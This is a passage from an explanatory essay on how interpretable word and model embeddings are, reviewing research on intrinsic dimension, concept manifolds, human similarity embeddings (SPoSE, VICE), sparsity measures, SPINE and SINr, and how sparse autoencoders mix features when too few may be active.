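With an embedding the researcher has all the columns, so the middle term drops out. A table with a true participation ratio of 50 would measure about 33 on 100 items and about 48 on 1,000. Comparing two embeddings tested on different numbers of items therefore requires a correction, which Chun and colleagues supply. Noise instead raises the measured ratio towards the number of columns, because it adds a little variance in every direction. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each row is an average over the contexts in which a token appears, and the variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training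 runs. The paper corrects for the noise by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between them, since independent noise in the halves cancels out on average.

In a related problem, noise can inflate TwoNN's estimate when the sample is large. Facco and colleagues took a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 directions. TwoNN correctly estimated 2 dimensions from about 1,000 points, but the estimate rose with more points because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to dominate the distances between them. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

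### Concepts that take up several dimensions

Recent work on language models has found concepts that have one intrinsic dimension but occupy several directions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break.

The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal axes captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. A sparse dictionary, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, represents the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The concept therefore has one dimension if we count position along the curve, six if we count principal axes, and ten if we count dictionary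 features.

When the researchers replaced only the part of the vector that lies in this six-dimensional subspace, they changed where the model broke lines. The model does not store the character count along one straight direction, although a simpler analysis could suggest that it does, because a linear formula predicts the count from the vector almost perfectly (R² = 0.985).

The one-dimensional description is the easiest to understand, since "characters so far in this line" is a single idea. Someone who has only the ten features must label each one and then notice that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a complexity tax. It is hard to avoid because the researcher has to know which variable to look for, and many concepts are much more difficult to put on a scale than a character count.

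Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for days of the week, temperatures, ages and colours in another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They show that a sparse autoencoder can represent such a concept either with a small, fixed group of features that spans the whole subspace containing the curve, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with more features than necessary and inconsistent roles among them. A person who inspects one of these features alone may find no meaning in it or misinterpret it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

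Intrinsic dimension is a limited proxy for interpretability. A low value means that a short description of the items may exist, but people who read an embedding column by column don't get that description, and the number of columns can be far larger than the intrinsic dimension.

### The case for few dimensions

Some of the best evidence for compactness comes from an embedding built from human judgements. In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online workers uncaptioned photographs of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds, and asked which was least like the other two. Unlike an intrusion test, this task has no right answer. A tomato might go with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both. The researchers collected about 1.45 million judgements, covering only 0.13% of the possible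 triplets.

Their method, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding), gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, and the probability that people pair i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Training adjusts the vectors to make the recorded choices probable, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all their entries. The penalty also reduces the number of dimensions. If two columns are nearly identical, training can replace them with a single column equal to their sum divided by √2. This barely changes any similarity but lowers the penalty on those columns by about 29%. The researchers started with 90 dimensions, discarded those whose average had shrunk below 0.02, and were left with 49.

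These 49 dimensions predicted people's choices on new triplets 63.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model could have done better than about 67.3% because people disagree with each other. A 300-dimensional embedding derived from text and a dictionary-like database scored 49.3%. A few dozen dimensions therefore seem to be enough to describe people's judgements about a very wide range of objects, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a whole embedding.

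To find out what the axes meant, the researchers used a list of 5,929 properties that people had named for objects, such as "made of metal". For the 496 objects in both collections, they predicted each dimension from these properties and compared the predictions with the actual values for objects left out of the fit. Some dimensions clearly corresponded to animals, metal, wood or redness, but the median correlation was 0.58, so the properties account for only about a third of the variance in a typical dimension. This may be partly because the lists record whether an object has a property but not to what degree, and because people leave out many properties that seem too obvious to mention.

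The small number of dimensions does not explain this readability. SPoSE's predictions depend only on dot products, so rotating the 49 columns would leave them unchanged. The rotated table would be just as compact by every count above, but its axes would probably be as unreadable as those of B. The requirement that entries be non-negative and the penalty on their sum together rule out most rotations.

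Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.02 by hand. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a statistical rule. VICE learns a value and an uncertainty for every entry in the table. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose entries are above zero with at least 95% probability, after correcting for testing many objects at once. It then removes every dimension with five or fewer such objects, a threshold that researchers commonly use for lists of properties. Training stops when the number of remaining dimensions has not changed for a long stretch, such as 500 passes through the data.

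On the object judgements, VICE kept an average of 44 dimensions, compared with 52 for SPoSE in the same experiments, and the two predicted people's choices equally well (63.8% and 63.7%). About 87% of VICE's dimensions had a close match in runs that started from different random values, compared with 81% for SPoSE. This makes VICE's dimensions more useful to interpret, because there is little point in naming a dimension that doesn't reappear when the model is retrained.

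On a smaller set of 36 foods, VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16, with almost the same accuracy (69.3% and 69.8%). The number of dimensions needed to explain a set of judgements evidently depends a good deal on the method. The pruning rule also doesn't test whether people can understand a dimension. It would delete all three columns of A, since each applies to only two words, and in a table of 1,854 objects it would delete a clear dimension that applied to only four. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that VICE's dimensions are as interpretable as SPoSE's because the constraints are similar, and they show examples, but a new test on people would be stronger evidence.

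### Do people do better with fewer inputs?

Neither of these projects varied how many dimensions a person had to deal with. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, where they varied the number of inputs to a prediction model. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City.

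In the first experiment, one group of the 1,250 participants worked alone and the others had help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave to each input, while others saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions (after rounding) for nearly all apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

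People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. This supports compactness, at least when the aim is to anticipate what a model will do.

People with the visible two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. Their final estimates were not meaningfully better either. Simplicity also did not help them catch mistakes. Both models overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because they gave bathrooms a large weight, and people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not.

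A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

These inputs had plain names, such as "number of bathrooms", but the columns of an embedding have no names. The experiments therefore measure how hard it is to keep track of several quantities that one already understands. They don't show that a smaller embedding is easier to understand, and compression can make the columns harder to name.

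### What compression costs

The participation ratio of A suggests that two columns would almost be enough. If we keep only two principal axes, we retain 99.4% of the variance and get this table:

| Word | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.82 | 0 |
| dog | 0.65 | 0 |
| car | −0.41 | 0.71 |
| bus | −0.33 | 0.57 |
| apple | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| pear | −0.33 | −0.57 |

The groups remain and are slightly tighter, but three concepts now share two axes. The first axis separates animals from vehicles and fruit, and the second separates vehicles from fruit. The three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis. A patient reader could still work out a table this small, but with hundreds of concepts in a few dozen columns, most columns would be mixtures, as in the small networks that packed five features into two dimensions.

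Measures of fidelity might not reveal this. *Measure Before You Look* proposes checking a compressed embedding by comparing the dimensionality around each item before and after compression, using the participation ratio and two local measures. This comparison can show whether compression has distorted the arrangement of the items, but the table above preserves that arrangement almost perfectly and still has no column for fruit.

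Adding dimensions can separate concepts again. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a method that converts dense word vectors into longer ones whose entries are mostly zero. Three judges took a word intrusion test on the 25 highest-variance dimensions of each version. They did better with the longer vectors, and their agreement rose from 57% to 71%. This shows that longer vectors can be easier to interpret than shorter ones for the same words, but not that extra dimensions help by themselves, because sparsity increased too.

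One experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) changed GloVe's training objective so that each column would stand for a concept chosen in advance. They assigned each column a group of related words from *Roget's Thesaurus* and added a term to the objective that pushes those words towards high values in that column. Words outside the group also get high values there if they occur in similar contexts. "Mujahideen", for example, ended up high in the warfare column, although it was not in the thesaurus group.

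They trained versions with 200, 300 and 400 columns and scored them automatically against their earlier collection of 110 word categories. In the most lenient version of the score, a program takes the 25 words with the highest values in a column, counts how many belong to a given category, and divides by five. It repeats this with longer lists, with the lowest-valued words and with every other category, then keeps the best result. A column can therefore score 100 with only five matching words out of 25. The table shows the average score over all columns and the correlation between the new embedding's word similarities and human ratings.

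| Columns | Score, ordinary GloVe | Score, thesaurus method | Word similarity, thesaurus method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 0.557 |
| 300 | 29.2 | 65.2 | 0.579 |
| 400 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 0.586 |

Interpretability fell as the number of columns rose, while the embedding became slightly better at capturing similarity. Şenel and colleagues explain that it is harder to make every column interpretable when there are more of them. But the concepts also changed with the number of columns. The researchers set a minimum group size of 76 words to get 200 groups, and lowered it to 36 to get 400. The larger embeddings therefore include narrower concepts, which have fewer words to anchor a column and may match none of the 110 categories well.

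An average score can also fall while the number of readable columns rises. If the 200 original columns had kept their scores, the next 100 would have averaged about 56 and the 100 after that about 52. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers retrained each table from the start. Columns with those scores are less readable than the first 200 but still far more readable than ordinary GloVe's. Someone who wants an axis for a narrow concept would be better off with 400 columns. The trend was measured only with the automatic score. Şenel and colleagues also ran an intrusion test, in which people found 71% of intruders with the new method and 28% with ordinary GloVe, but only at 300 columns.

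SPINE, the sparse embedding from the last section, shows the opposite trend. Subramanian and colleagues expanded finished 300-column tables to 1,000 columns, and judges picked out the intruder far more often in the expanded versions. The two results are compatible because the methods use extra columns differently. In the thesaurus method, each new column must represent a new concept, and the researchers run out of broad, well-populated concepts. In SPINE, the information in the original table stays fixed, and extra columns make room to separate concepts that had shared an axis. Even in SPINE, adding columns did not always help, since 1,000 columns worked better than the other sizes the team tried during tuning.

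SPINE was originally trained on 15,000 words. When Şenel and colleagues trained it on nearly 288,000, its word similarities had an average correlation of only 0.207 with human ratings, compared with 0.552 for the GloVe table it came from. It is unclear how much of this loss came from using settings chosen for a smaller vocabulary, but a table with easily named columns can evidently lose much of the original's usefulness.

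The number of dimensions also matters less to someone who only wants to understand one item. In SPoSE, a typical object has nonzero values on 14 of the 49 dimensions, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that between 6 and 11 of them account for most of the predictive performance. A person has to look at perhaps ten numbers to see why the embedding treats a tomato and a lipstick as similar, but has to learn all 49 dimensions to check the whole embedding. Expanding an embedding to 1,000 dimensions makes the whole much slower to check, but it can make a single item quicker to understand if nearly all of each item's values are zero.

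## Sparsity: how few features describe each item

Sparsity measures how few of an embedding's entries are active. It has more support from tests on people than dimensionality does, but most of that support comes from methods that changed several things at once.

### Sparse rows and sparse columns

Sparsity can describe either the items in an embedding or its features. An item is sparse if few features are active for it, so its row is mostly zeros. This makes it easier to understand why the embedding places a word such as "tomato" where it does. A feature is sparse if it is active for few items, so its column is mostly zeros. Such a feature is easier to name because its name has to describe fewer words.

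Both properties depend on the same nonzero entries, so if the average item has 5% of features active, the average feature is active for 5% of items. But neither property guarantees the other. If all six words in the example had a 1 in the first column and zeros elsewhere, each word would have only one active feature, but that feature would be active for every word and so couldn't distinguish between them. Conversely, if every feature is active for only 1% of items, the average item has ten active features in a table of 1,000 columns, which a person could read, but about 655 in an SAE with 65,536 features.

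### Four measures

For a row with n entries, the usual measures are:

- L0: the number of entries that are not zero
- L1: the sum of the entries' absolute values
- Hoyer's measure: (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1), where L2 is the length of the vector
- Gini index: 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ/L1) × (n − k + ½)/n, where c₁ to cₙ are the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest

The Gini index is the one economists use for inequality of income. A sparse vector is very unequal, since a few entries hold nearly everything. Hoyer's measure runs from 0, when all entries are the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The formulas work equally well on columns. For the word "cat" in the three small embeddings, they give:

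| Measure | A | B | C | If every entry doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | unchanged |
| L1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | doubles |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | unchanged |
| Gini | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.67 | unchanged |

With three entries, the highest possible Gini index is 0.67. The other five words have the same values as "cat" on every measure except L1, which is 20% lower for "dog", "bus" and "pear" because their vectors are shorter. This dependence on length is L1's main weakness as a measure of sparsity, since "dog" is no sparser than "cat". L1 is popular in training because it falls smoothly as an entry shrinks, whereas L0 stays the same until the entry reaches exactly zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the entry. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) includes proofs that rescaling a vector changes neither Hoyer's measure nor the Gini index.

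L0 ignores scale but is very sensitive to tiny values. If "cat" in A were (1, 0.01, 0.01), its L0 would rise from 1 to 3, while Hoyer's measure would fall only to 0.97 and the Gini index to 0.65. Researchers can avoid this by counting only entries above some threshold, but then the count depends on both the threshold and scale, because doubling every entry can push more of them over the threshold.

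*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests common measures against six criteria. "Robin Hood", as *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) defines it, requires sparsity to fall when part of a larger entry is moved to a smaller one. L1 fails this because the transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Under the other five criteria, sparsity should stay the same when the vector is rescaled ("Scaling") or repeated ("Cloning") and fall when every entry grows by the same amount ("Rising Tide"). It should rise when one entry becomes enormous ("Bill Gates") or when zeros are appended ("Babies"). Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer's measure fails only on cloning, which doesn't matter if the number of columns is fixed.

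L0, with a sensible threshold, can be a better measure of how readable an item is than the Gini index, because it counts the features a person has to consider. Duplicating every column of A would give each word two active features to look up instead of one. L0 would double, but the Gini index would remain 0.67. Adding an empty column to A would raise the Gini index to 0.75 without changing the reader's task. The other measures are better for comparing the shape of vectors.

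All four measures detect the rotation that turned A into B, which the dimension counts in the last section could not, but none detects the scrambled meanings in C. Column sparsity doesn't either, because each column is active for two of the six words in both A and C.

### Why people might prefer sparse descriptions

The usual argument for sparsity comes from feature norms, which are lists of the properties people name when researchers ask them to describe things. Subramanian and colleagues note that people typically give a few characteristic properties for each word, with limited overlap between words. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but nobody would mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty, because there are endless things a city lacks.

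The last point supports non-negativity as well as sparsity. If entries can be negative, a reader has to work out what each end of a column means. Features can also cancel each other out, so a large value in one column may have little effect on the item's similarity to others. But non-negativity alone does little to make columns interpretable. Adding 1/3 to every entry of B removes all of its negative values and preserves every distance. Cat becomes (0, 1, 1), car (1, 0, 1) and apple (1, 1, 0). The first column is now high for everything except animals, so it describes words by what they are not, as in the Statue of Liberty example. This arrangement scores poorly on sparsity, because most things are not animals and so have high values in that column.

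In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) suggest that each item should have roughly ten features. They base this on how many properties people list for a thing and on classic experiments about how many items people can hold in memory. The embedding table as a whole still needs many columns because different words need different properties.

This argument is suggestive at best. Feature norms show how people describe things they already know, not how they make sense of an unfamiliar table. The lists are also probably sparser than people's knowledge, since people leave out obvious features. And a table can match the length of these lists without matching their content, as C does.

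### From NNSE to overcomplete vectors

Murphy and colleagues put these ideas into practice in 2012 with Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE). Their method approximates a table of how often words occur together as the product of two tables. The first has a row for each word, and its entries must be non-negative. The second gives the pattern of co-occurrence that each column of the first stands for. An L1 penalty pushes most of the words' entries to zero. The resulting embedding had 1,000 columns, compared with the 300 typical of dense methods. Murphy and colleagues also required good performance on standard language tasks. Guillot and colleagues point out that raw co-occurrence counts are already interpretable, since each column stands for a known word, but that they perform poorly.

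A later extension of NNSE learns from text and images together. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) reports that these joint embeddings describe human conceptual knowledge more faithfully than dense embeddings learned from the same data.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) starts instead from finished dense vectors, so it can use any existing embedding. For each dense vector x, it looks for a longer vector a and a shared table of directions D that minimise

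‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The first two terms are the same as in the SAE loss from the first section, and the third keeps the directions from growing. The method has no encoder, so it has to solve for each word's vector instead of calculating it in one step. The researchers applied it to four dense embeddings. The last column of the table below gives the number of columns in each embedding multiplied by the share of nonzero entries.

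| Starting vectors | Columns before | Columns after | Zeros | Active features per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 270 |
| Skip-gram (word2vec) | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 240 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 67 |

In a table that is 91% zeros, the average word still has about 270 active features, hardly fewer than the 300 numbers it started with. The number of active features may also vary a lot between words. In the sparse global context table, which should average ten active features per word, three animal words shared 102 active features.

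In the intrusion test of these vectors, mentioned in the last section, the figures rose from 57% to 71%. The paper's text describes these figures as agreement between judges, but its results table lists them as accuracy and puts agreement at 70% and 77%. The vectors could have negative entries, so the gain did not depend on non-negativity. The judges saw high-variance columns, which may be easier to read than most.

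### How SPINE works

SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, also converts dense vectors, but it uses an autoencoder with 1,000 features. Each feature's value z lies between 0 and 1, because the network replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The loss has three terms:

- Reconstruction: the average over words of ‖x − x̂‖²
- Average sparsity: the sum over features of max(0, ρ − ρ*)², where ρ is the feature's average value over all words and ρ* is a target, set to 0.15
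- Partial sparsity: the average over words of Σ z(1 − z), summed over features

During training, the researchers add random noise to the input so that the network learns features that don't depend on small details.

The average sparsity term acts on columns, penalising any feature whose average value over the vocabulary is above 0.15. This alone would not produce zeros, since a feature with a value of 0.15 for every word would incur no penalty. The partial sparsity term penalises such intermediate values. It uses the product z(1 − z), which is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5, so it pushes every value towards 0 or 1. Together, the two terms favour features that are fully active for at most about 15% of words. In the training vocabulary of 15,000 words, that is up to 2,250 words per feature, and up to 150 active features for the average word.

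Subramanian and colleagues also tried the usual L1 penalty and found that it worked worse. They explain this with an example in which two features each take the value 0 or 1. In one table, the first feature is off for every word and the second is on for every word. In another, each feature is on for half of the words. L1 is the same for both because every word has exactly one active feature, even though the first table doesn't distinguish any word from another. With a target of 0.15, the average sparsity term is about 0.72 for the first table and 0.25 for the second, so SPINE's penalty favors the second, more useful table. This is again the difference between sparse rows and sparse columns, because SPINE's penalty depends on how the active entries are spread over the features and L1 doesn't.

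At similar reconstruction error, adding the partial sparsity term made SPINE's embeddings 22% sparser with GloVe input and 67% sparser with word2vec input.

### What people made of SPINE

Subramanian and colleagues ran the same intrusion test on SPINE and the overcomplete vectors as on the original dense embeddings, using 300 randomly chosen dimensions from the 1,000 in each. The table shows how often the majority's choice was correct and, in brackets, how often all three workers agreed.

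| Starting vectors | Original | Overcomplete | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97% (22%) | 28.18% (21%) | 68.35% (47%) |
| word2vec | 26.08% (18%) | 41.75% (28%) | 74.83% (48%) |

SPINE's advantage is far too large to be chance, and it is some of the best evidence that sparse, non-negative features can be much easier to interpret than dense ones. However, the middle column shows that sparsity alone isn't enough. The overcomplete vectors are sparse and have the same number of columns as SPINE's, but those made from GloVe did only five points better than GloVe, which is within sampling error for 300 questions. They may even have been sparser than SPINE's, because the overcomplete method produced more than 90% zeros in the paper that introduced it, whereas SPINE's target allows features to be active up to about 15% of the time.

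Part of the gap may come from how the two groups chose their settings. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE on topic coherence, an automatic score of how well the top words in each column go together. Earlier work had found that this score correlates with human evaluations, so they were selecting for something close to what the intrusion test measures. The settings for the overcomplete vectors came from a word similarity task, and Subramanian and colleagues say that doing well on that task does not necessarily go with coherence. They also used 1,000 columns for those vectors to match SPINE, although the original paper had used 3,000 for GloVe. A fairer comparison would tune both methods for the same goal. A test of sparsity would vary only the strength of the sparsity penalty and have people judge each version.

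With 500 dimensions, coherence and interpretability got worse. With 2,000 or more they improved, but performance on language tasks fell severely. At 1,000, the drop in performance was modest. For embeddings derived from word2vec, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.684 to 0.628, while accuracy at classifying questions rose from 88.4% to 92.4%.

Subramanian and colleagues also call vectors "highly interpretable" in the extreme case from the first section, where every word has its own dimension. But these vectors would score near chance on the intrusion test. Only one word in each column would have a nonzero value, so the program would have to choose the other three "top" words arbitrarily from thousands tied at zero. Sparsity makes a feature easier to name only if enough words still have nonzero values to show what they have in common.

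SPINE's scores also come from a small vocabulary of common words. Prouteau and colleagues trained it on 330 million words of French news, with a vocabulary of 323,000, and gave 19 master's students in language technology an intrusion test. Each question had three top words and one intruder, and the students could also answer that they were hesitating between two words or saw no odd one out. They confidently picked the intruder only 36% of the time. This is much lower than SPINE's original scores, but the extra options make the two tests hard to compare. The students confidently picked a wrong word in another 14% of cases, so when they committed to an answer, they were right 72% of the time. In 19% of cases, they saw no coherence among the words.

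### Why sparsity can work without knowing any meanings

A sparsity penalty contains no information about meaning, so when it produces columns that people can name, their meaning comes from the dense vectors. GloVe and word2vec already place related words near each other, as Subramanian and colleagues stress, and an autoencoder has to preserve enough of this arrangement to reconstruct its input. If a feature can be active for only a small share of words, the autoencoder often achieves the lowest loss by activating it for words that are close together, which tend to be related. SPINE would produce something like C only if its input already placed cats next to buses.

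On this account, sparsity should help most when the underlying representation is organised in a way that people recognise. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, by applying the same sparse method to people and to an image network. The human data were 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, covering the same 1,854 kinds of object as the SPoSE embedding in the last section. For the network, VGG-16, they generated 20 million such judgements from its responses to 24,102 photographs. In each set of three images, they paired the two whose vectors had the largest dot product and treated the third as the odd one out.

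They then fitted an embedding to each set of judgements with VICE, which makes the dimensions sparse and non-negative. The human judgements produced 68 dimensions and the network's 70. Two experts from the laboratory, who did not know which embedding a dimension came from, looked at each dimension's top images and rated whether it reflected one concept, several concepts, or nothing they could interpret. A third rater settled disagreements.

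The uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 3.83% of the variance in the human embedding and 8.02% in the network's. Four other image networks also had fewer interpretable dimensions than people did. Mahner and colleagues correctly conclude that sparse and non-negative embeddings do not necessarily have interpretable dimensions. Still, the results are encouraging, since dimensions judged interpretable accounted for about 92% of the variance in the network's embedding. When the experts classified each dimension as visual or semantic, they found only five of the human dimensions (about 7%) and six of the network's (about 9%) unclear. The study had no dense embedding for comparison, so it can't show how much sparsity helped. It does show that the same constraints can produce more or less interpretable dimensions depending on what they are applied to.

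The ratings may also overstate how interpretable the network's dimensions are. One dimension seemed to represent animals, and its values correlated well with those of a human dimension for animals. But when Mahner and colleagues looked for images on which the two differed, they found animals with very low values on the network's dimension, and cages, mesh and natural objects with high ones. Another dimension seemed to represent string but also had high values for things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. A person who saw only the top images would have given both dimensions partly wrong names.

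### Does the sparsity of a feature predict how readable it is?

The evidence so far compares whole embeddings. If sparsity is a good proxy, it should also help distinguish readable from unreadable features within a network. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this with the human scores they had collected for units in image networks. They reasoned that a unit that seldom fires might respond to something particular, which people would recognise more easily.

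They used two measures of column sparsity. For each image, a convolutional unit produces a map with one value per location. The first measure is the share of locations where the value is zero or less, averaged over a large set of photographs. The second is the share of photographs for which every value in the map is zero or less. The first had "only a weak, non-significant relation" to how often people chose the right image, and the second had no strong relation either. The researchers also tried local contrast, which is higher when a unit's activity is concentrated in one part of the image. It did no better, with rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 across networks.

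These results count against using sparsity to choose which units of an ordinary network a person should examine. They don't rule out a modest relation, because with 84 units per network, a real correlation below about 0.2 would not be statistically significant, and with about 30 answers per unit, noise in the scores makes any correlation look weaker. These networks were also not trained to have sparse units. A unit in a dense network can be inactive most of the time for many reasons, and may respond to several unrelated things when it does fire. SPINE's result concerns the effect of forcing every feature to be sparse during training, and it could hold even if sparser individual features were no more interpretable than others.

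### Sparse features that change between runs

Sparsity doesn't guarantee that the features someone has named will survive retraining. Prouteau and colleagues trained several kinds of embedding ten times each on the same two collections of English text and measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that differed between runs. If two runs agree on 5 of a word's 25 nearest neighbours, for example, the variation is 0.8. It was between 0.38 and 0.50 for dense word2vec vectors and mostly above 0.8 for SPINE's sparse ones. SPINE starts from word2vec vectors, so it inherits their instability, and its own training seems to add more.

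SINr, a sparse method in the same study, is very stable. It builds a network in which words are linked if they occur together, then finds communities of closely linked words. Each community becomes a column, and a word's value in that column depends on how many of its links go to that community. Most words link to only some of the communities, so the table is sparse without any penalty. The only random step is the search for communities, which gave almost the same result every time, and the words' neighbours hardly changed between runs. The difference in stability between SPINE and SINr therefore seems to come from how they are trained, not from sparsity.

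Standard benchmarks can easily miss this kind of instability. Guillot and colleagues also trained each method ten times and measured how well its similarities matched human ratings for 3,000 pairs of words. On the larger collection of text, SPINE looked very stable, with a mean correlation of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.006. The pairs range from near-synonyms to unrelated words, so a model can rank them roughly correctly in every run even if tiny differences change which words are closest. Neither result directly shows how many of SPINE's features reappear after retraining, which Muttenthaler and colleagues did measure for VICE.

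### Cutting each item down to ten features

Even the sparse methods are far above the target of ten features per word. Guillot and colleagues trained a version of SPINE with 4,460 columns and 95% zeros, which still leaves the average word with more than 200 active features. They therefore tried keeping only the k largest values in each row and setting the rest to zero.

Cutting each word to about 50 features barely changed SPINE's match with human similarity ratings and improved SINr's, perhaps because the weak entries were mostly noise. With ten features, all of the methods did worse but kept a good part of the information. Even dense word2vec vectors did well with only their 50 largest entries out of 300. The columns of word2vec are unreadable, so cutting entries made the embedding much sparser without making it any easier to understand.

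A short row in SINr can be quite informative. The three strongest features for "mint" have top words about cooking (such as "oregano" and "diced"), guitars ("Gibson" and "Ibanez") and coins ("minting" and "coinages"). The guitar feature appears because the training text included classified advertisements for guitars in mint condition. A dense vector would contain the same three senses, but a reader could not identify them from its columns.

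Guillot and colleagues did not test whether people can understand a word by combining ten such features, but they describe this as a next step. Their cut happens after training, so it leaves the features themselves unchanged. Forcing a model to use very few features during training is riskier, because the model may mix several concepts into one feature.

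## When more sparsity makes features worse

Researchers can test this risk directly by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on vectors generated from features they chose, then checking whether it finds those features. In these tests, an SAE that is too sparse learns wrong features, yet the standard way of comparing SAEs still favours it.

The standard comparison plots reconstruction error against L0, and the SAE with the lower error at a given L0 counts as better. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a matter of convenience, since a lower value gives shorter descriptions and a higher value gives more accurate ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still follows this practice, plotting the accuracy of a new collection of SAEs at L0 values of 80 and 160. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue instead that L0 has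 a correct value, the "true L0", which is the number of features present in the average item.

### Why mixing lowers the error

A calculation in their paper shows what goes wrong when an SAE's L0 is below the true L0. It involves two concepts, called "animal" and "dog" here for illustration. The model represents them as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a dog's vector is the sum of the two. Of all items, 40% are dogs, 40% are other animals and 20% are neither, so the average item contains 1.2 concepts. The SAE has one feature for each concept but can use only one at a time.

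If the SAE's "animal" feature points exactly along the "animal" direction, it reconstructs animals other than dogs perfectly. For dogs it misses the "dog" part, which gives a squared error of 1 and brings the average error to 0.4. If the feature is instead 0.6 parts "animal" and 0.4 parts "dog", rescaled to length 1, the error rises to 0.308 for other animals but falls to 0.077 for dogs. The average error drops to 0.154, so training favours the mixture.

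Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a simplified SAE that has no offsets and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Suppose some items contain more features than the SAE may use. Take a correct feature i and tilt it by a small amount ε towards a feature j that the SAE sometimes has to leave out. The average error then changes by about

−2ε × P × M

where P is the probability that i is active while j is present but left out, and M is the average product of their strengths in those cases. The tilt also does some harm, but the harm grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the error. Starting from the correct features doesn't help, because training moves away from them.

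### Toy models with known answers

Their smallest experiment has five true features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch and can therefore have a fractional L0.

At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. When L0 was set to 1.8 and training started from the correct solution, the SAE's features for the four unrelated concepts each absorbed some of the shared one, but nothing of each other. When the correlation was reversed, so that the shared feature tended to be absent when the others were present, each of the four absorbed a negative amount of it. Negative correlations are common in language. A feature for French poetry might contain a small negative Harry Potter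 component because the two subjects rarely come up together.

An SAE's offset helps explain why the sign follows the correlation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two true ones. When the two occurred independently, the SAE's feature matched the first exactly, and the offset contained the second at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of items in which it occurred. In another run, the second was present in 10% of items that had the first and 20% of those that did not, and the SAE's feature contained a negative amount of the second. The offset seems to supply the average amount of whatever is missing, and the feature seems to correct this average for the items on which it is active. Chanin et al. call this mixing feature hedging. In their experiments it happens because the SAE has too few features, whereas in *Sparse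 but Wrong* it happens because too few can be active at once.

The larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* uses 50 true features with random correlations in 100 dimensions, and the true L0 is 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, an SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, the mixing affected every feature.

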